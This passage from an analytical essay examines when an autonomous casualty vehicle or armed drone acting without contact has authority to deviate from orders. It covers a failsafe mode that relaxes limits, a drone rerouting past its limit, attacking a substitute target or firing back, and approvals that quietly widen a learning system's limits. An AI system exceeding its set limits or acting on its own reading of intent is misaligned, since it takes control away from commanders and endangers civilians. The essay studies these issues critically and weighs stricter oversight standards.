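The last test is whether testers had seen the system behave this way in similar conditions, and whether the commander knew about it. It builds on American commanders' duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. In *Command Responsibility*, US Army lawyer Miller (2021) quotes Michael Meier, a senior adviser to the Army on the law of war. Meier thinks a commander should first consider what a weapon was designed to do and what tests have shown it can "reliably and consistently do".

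In the story, the army had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for such missions in the preceding months. Nobody had programmed a response to this tree, but the commander knew that debris often blocked the route. If testers had tried the vehicle on a good variety of blocked tracks, they had tested and foreseen this kind of detour.

The vehicle's response to the failed message is more worrying. Hepworth and colleagues explain that when the vehicle lost contact, it acted with more freedom and relaxed some of its limits, which they call a failsafe mode. This suited a vehicle carrying a casualty. On an armed system, the same design would give the software the most freedom when nobody could supervise it, and an enemy could trigger it by jamming the radio. A commander would need to know about this mode before launch and might reasonably ask engineers to disable it.

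Passing this test does not mean that anyone gave permission. A commander who knows that a vehicle is good at finding its way round trees has a sound reason to authorise detours, but they remain unauthorised until the commander approves them.

### Where the tests disagree

The armed drone on the coast road gives a wider range of cases than the casualty vehicle. Suppose that it has lost its link and that one of the following happens:

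- **Reroute.** Cloud covers part of the road. The drone goes round it over the sea, 1.3 kilometres from the road, although its limit is one kilometre.
- **Delay.** The drone's third lap takes 24 minutes. This is only two minutes longer than the lap before, as the order allows, but a warning could now take 26 minutes to reach the ships, and the militia needs only 25 to fire.
- **Abort.** The drone is diving on a launcher that is about to fire. A motorcyclist stops 100 metres away, inside the 150-metre safety distance, and the drone breaks off.
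- **Substitute target.** An operator has restricted the drone to one particular launcher. That launcher disappears into a tunnel, and the drone attacks a different one on the same road.
- **Self-defence.** Men in a pickup truck shoot at the drone, and it fires back.

The table shows whether each adjustment would be authorised if one test alone decided the matter.

| Adjustment | Letter | Intent | Material change | Direction | Tested and foreseen |
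|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody else is using that airspace | No answer | Yes, if testers included bad weather |
| Delay | Yes | No | No | No answer | No, if testers flew only single laps |
| Abort | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute target | No | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| Self-defence | No | Doubtful | No | No | Probably not |

The letter and intent tests give opposite answers for the reroute and the delay. The reroute breaks a stated limit but keeps the patrol useful, while the delay stays within the stated limit but leaves the ships unprotected. An investigator who relied only on the letter test would blame the drone's planner for a harmless detour and miss the delay, which could have led to deaths.

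That does not justify letting the drone exceed the one-kilometre limit whenever its software identifies a good reason to. Staff may have set the limit to keep the drone away from a helicopter route missing from its data. The commander could instead allow a wider lane over the sea in bad weather, so that the approval's wording again matches its intent.

The abort is authorised because the order allowed no one within 150 metres. The material change test also permits it, since the motorcyclist's arrival means that someone would have to make a new judgement to continue the attack, but not to stop it. The result of the intent test is less clear, because the commander mainly wanted to protect the ships and the launcher may now hit one. The staff may regret their limit if that happens, but the drone still complied with it.

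Attacking the substitute target would be unauthorised, however well it fits the commander's intent and however well the recognition software performs in tests, because nobody with engagement authority has looked at that target. The commander presumably wants fewer launchers on the road, and the software may recognise the second launcher as reliably as the first. But the operator may have had a reason for allowing only one. The second launcher's crew might be negotiating a surrender, for example, or the launcher might be beside a school.

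#### A drone that shoots back

Self-defence is the hardest of these cases to fit into existing rules, because those rules mostly concern people. Troops may defend themselves without waiting for permission, since they could die while waiting. A drone has no life to protect, but its owners may still have good reasons to defend it, for example if the evacuation ships rely on it for warning.

A drone that had lost its link and fired at a truck full of militiamen would probably count as unsupervised and as attacking people rather than equipment, so the American directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft would not cover it. Even if it did, the exemption would only excuse the weapon from senior review, not give the drone permission to fire.

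A commander who wants the drone to survive can authorise less dangerous responses in advance, such as climbing or turning out to sea. If only shooting back would save the drone, the commander should decide before launch whether saving it would justify a fight. Otherwise, the engineers who wrote its default settings will have made that decision.

#### Combining the tests

When the tests give different results, going by the majority would be a poor way to decide, because a change could pass three tests out of five and still be an attack that nobody had authority to order.

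It makes more sense to weigh the tests differently for force and for movement. A system should use force only if the order covers the target, place and time, and no material change calls for a new judgement. A good purpose could not make up for missing engagement authority. Intent could count for more in movement, where it can fill gaps in the order as long as the system stays within its hard limits. Commanders should rely on software to fill those gaps only if testers have tried it on similar problems. If the answer is still unclear, an armed system should normally choose the option that uses less force.

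Under this approach, the casualty vehicle's detour was probably authorised because it involved no force and the order did not specify what to do if nobody answered. If the commander had said "wait for my reply", the detour would have been unauthorised, even if it saved the soldier's life.

One more sentence in the order would have prevented the argument: "If you can't reach me within a minute, take any covered detour that keeps the total delay under seven minutes, and keep calling." On a 60-minute trip, this would have covered both delays, even when added together.

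### What later approval can do

The commander's message, "Detour approved", authorised the rest of the detour. It is less clear whether the message also authorised the part the vehicle had already driven.

There is legal precedent for treating later approval as prior approval. In 1840 Commander Joseph Denman of the Royal Navy landed at Gallinas, in what is now Sierra Leone, burned the buildings where slave traders held their captives, and freed more than 800 people. A Spanish trader named Buron sued Denman for the loss. The British government had not ordered the raid, but ministers approved it afterwards. In *Buron v Denman* (1848), an English court treated their approval as equivalent to a prior order, so Buron lost. One of the judges, Baron Parke, had doubts about this but did not press them.

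The court had to decide only whether Buron could recover damages from Denman personally. The government's approval moved responsibility from Denman to the state, but it did not change what his instructions had been on the morning of the raid.

Private law has a similar rule for agents. If an employee signs a contract without permission, the employer can usually adopt it, and the law then treats the employee as having had authority from the start. But adopting the contract generally can't take away rights that other people acquired in the meantime.

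These examples suggest that a commander can adopt the vehicle's decision, accept responsibility for it and decide that nobody deserves punishment. But when the vehicle left the track, it had only the authority its order gave it. If the commander had instead replied "Stop, there are mines ahead", the vehicle would have done the same thing up to that moment, on the same information. It would be odd if its authority at the tree depended on which reply it later received.

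Later approval also can't supply authority that the approver never had. If the detour crossed ground that brigade headquarters had reserved for artillery, the vehicle's commander had no authority to approve it beforehand and so can't approve it afterwards. A general's approval the next day can't make an unlawful attack lawful either.

The case is different if the order provides for confirmation afterwards. A commander might allow the vehicle to take any detour of up to ten minutes, as long as it reports the detour later. The authority then comes from the order, and the commander's later confirmation only acknowledges the report.

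#### Keeping the record straight

Armed forces could easily lose this distinction in their records. Suppose a vehicle makes twenty detours beyond its limit and the commander approves each one afterwards. If clerks record them all as "approved", the log will show no unauthorised deviations, although nobody approved any of the detours beforehand. It would be better to record separately what the order allowed at the time, what the commander permitted from then on, and how the commander judged the decision afterwards.

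This is especially important for software that learns from its missions. After reaching the hospital, Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle reviews the trip on its own to perform better in future. If it treats "Detour approved" as evidence that 7% was acceptable, it may allow 7% next time and 9% after another approval, in which case the commander would have raised the limit without meaning to.

The approvals would also be a biased sample, because commanders are more likely to approve a detour when the casualty survives. A reckless shortcut that happened to succeed would receive the same approval as a careful choice. Before using such decisions for training, engineers should therefore have people review them based on the information the vehicle had at the tree, without telling the reviewers how the trip ended.

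### Can commanders give machines an intent?

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to extend mission command to suitable machines, giving them an intent as well as limits. They think it would be a mistake to give machines only exact instructions, although these tests would then matter less.

Their military argument is that close supervision fails when forces need it most. An enemy can jam the link to a machine that depends on constant instructions, and a person who has to approve every step loses the advantage of the machine's speed. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them too tightly to act autonomously. They also point out that armed forces already assign responsibility through command, as when a colonel answers for what a battalion does without controlling each soldier's movements.

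The casualty story supports part of this argument. A vehicle with only a fixed route would have stopped at the tree.

American officials also emphasise intent. In the 2018 paper, they told other governments that the key issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. They distinguished this from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. The Air Force's ground-collision system takes control away from pilots but does what they would want. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) similarly describes autonomous functions as a way to carry out a commander's or operator's intent more accurately and reliably.

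The American papers mostly use "intent" in a different sense from Hepworth and colleagues. A pilot intends to avoid hitting the ground, and the software keeps the aircraft from doing so. An operator intends to destroy a particular tank, and the missile homes in on it. In these cases a person has chosen the result and the machine achieves it. By contrast, the casualty vehicle had to infer what its commander would want in a situation that the order did not cover. A government can support machines that achieve a chosen result without accepting machines that infer a commander's wishes, and Deveraux's account of US policy would rule out such inference for weapons.

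#### Machines and the chain of command

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, argues that machines can't be subordinates because they aren't part of the relationships of authority and obedience that make up a chain of command. Unlike a vehicle, a lieutenant understands that an order creates a duty, can refuse an unlawful order and may face a court-martial.

Pyle replies that commanders can still answer for machines, as they already answer for people they can't fully control. The Fitzgerald's captain had gone to bed when the officer on the bridge failed to call for him. The Navy removed the captain from command and brought charges, although it later dropped them for reasons unrelated to their merits. Pyle asks why a captain should be less responsible for an automated system, which is programmed and predictable, than for an officer who may break the rules. Holding captains responsible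 might also discourage them from using machines in situations where captains can't tell what will happen.

This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be responsible, but it does not show that the machine will interpret its orders well. Pyle also assumes that technology will respond consistently, which is reasonable for an autopilot that follows collision rules. Hepworth and colleagues, however, expect their more autonomous machines to behave less predictably than simpler ones. Pyle's comparison therefore becomes weaker as machines get more freedom to interpret an intent.

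#### Trust

Mission command also depends on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines fall short of this, because a vehicle does not return the confidence a commander may have in it. They think one-way confidence could be enough if the vehicle is reliable and people continue to oversee it.

They are probably right that it matters little whether a vehicle trusts its commander. Human subordinates need that trust because they risk their careers when they depart from an order, whereas a vehicle has no career to risk and will use as much initiative as its design allows, whoever is in charge.

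The commander's confidence in the machine is a bigger problem, because it may be misplaced. In the monograph *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, supports using mission command with these weapons and treats trust as the central difficulty. Michael cites Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey of American troops who direct air strikes. The troops regarded drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them.

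Experience with a machine could make people's trust in it more accurate, or it could just make them comfortable. In an example from Hepworth and colleagues, a supply vehicle keeps following one platoon's sergeant, and the soldiers conclude that it has become attached to the sergeant. In fact, a quirk in its software makes it prefer familiar signals when choosing whom to follow. The soldiers would feel they knew the vehicle well but would be wrong about what it would do if the sergeant were killed.

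#### Understanding

The strongest objection is that machines may not understand an intent well enough to act on it. In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" on whether machines could meet the principles of shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Much of their support for the change comes from the casualty story, which is weak evidence because they wrote it themselves and could just as easily have had the vehicle drive into a minefield. They also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured the machine's side of a shared understanding.

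The United States offered a possible reply in a 2024 submission to the United Nations. Under its approach, the test is whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, regardless of how sophisticated its reasoning is. This is convincing for a missile that homes in on a type of radar, because the missile doesn't need to understand air defence if it hits the right radars and nothing else.

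A test based on reliability is less convincing for command by intent, because testers can measure reliability only in the kinds of situation they have tried, and commanders give an intent mainly to cover situations nobody has foreseen. A vehicle may have handled a thousand fallen trees correctly and still respond badly when villagers wave it down because the bridge ahead is about to collapse.

Testing can narrow this gap. Before a mission, staff could present the vehicle's software with 100 invented situations and compare its choices with the commander's. This would be a much harder test than having the vehicle repeat its orders, which it could do without being able to apply them. Even if all 100 choices matched, the software's choices could still differ from the commander's in almost 3% of similar situations. That rate might be acceptable for choosing a track through a wood, but not for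 choosing whom to shoot.

Fifty vehicles running the same software may also all make the same mistake, such as taking a wrong turning. Fifty lieutenants who receive a badly worded order will probably interpret it in several ways, and some will ask what it means. Correcting the software once would correct all fifty vehicles, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

#### How much freedom to give

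Under Miller's compromise, commanders don't need direct control over every use of force, but designers must make it possible for them to understand what a weapon can and can't do and explain it to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. A commander could give such a weapon some freedom within those limits. These conditions don't require anyone to be able to call the weapon back.

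The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary on the American position, sets a stricter standard, under which commanders and operators must remain able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. Nobody could have overridden the casualty vehicle in the dead zone. If armed forces applied this standard literally to weapons, they could not let one keep attacking after it lost its link.

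Miller's conditions seem workable for unarmed vehicles and for weapons that seek easily recognised targets in unpopulated areas. For weapons used among civilians, the stricter standard is safer, at least until testers can better measure how machines interpret an order.

Armed forces also don't have to give every machine the same freedom. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that robots could have something like a rank, to show which kinds of mission they suit. An army could tie such a rank to test results. A new casualty vehicle might have to stop and ask before any detour. After enough successful trials on forest tracks, it could choose its own detours in forests, but it would go back to asking when the army sent it into a city or gave it new software.
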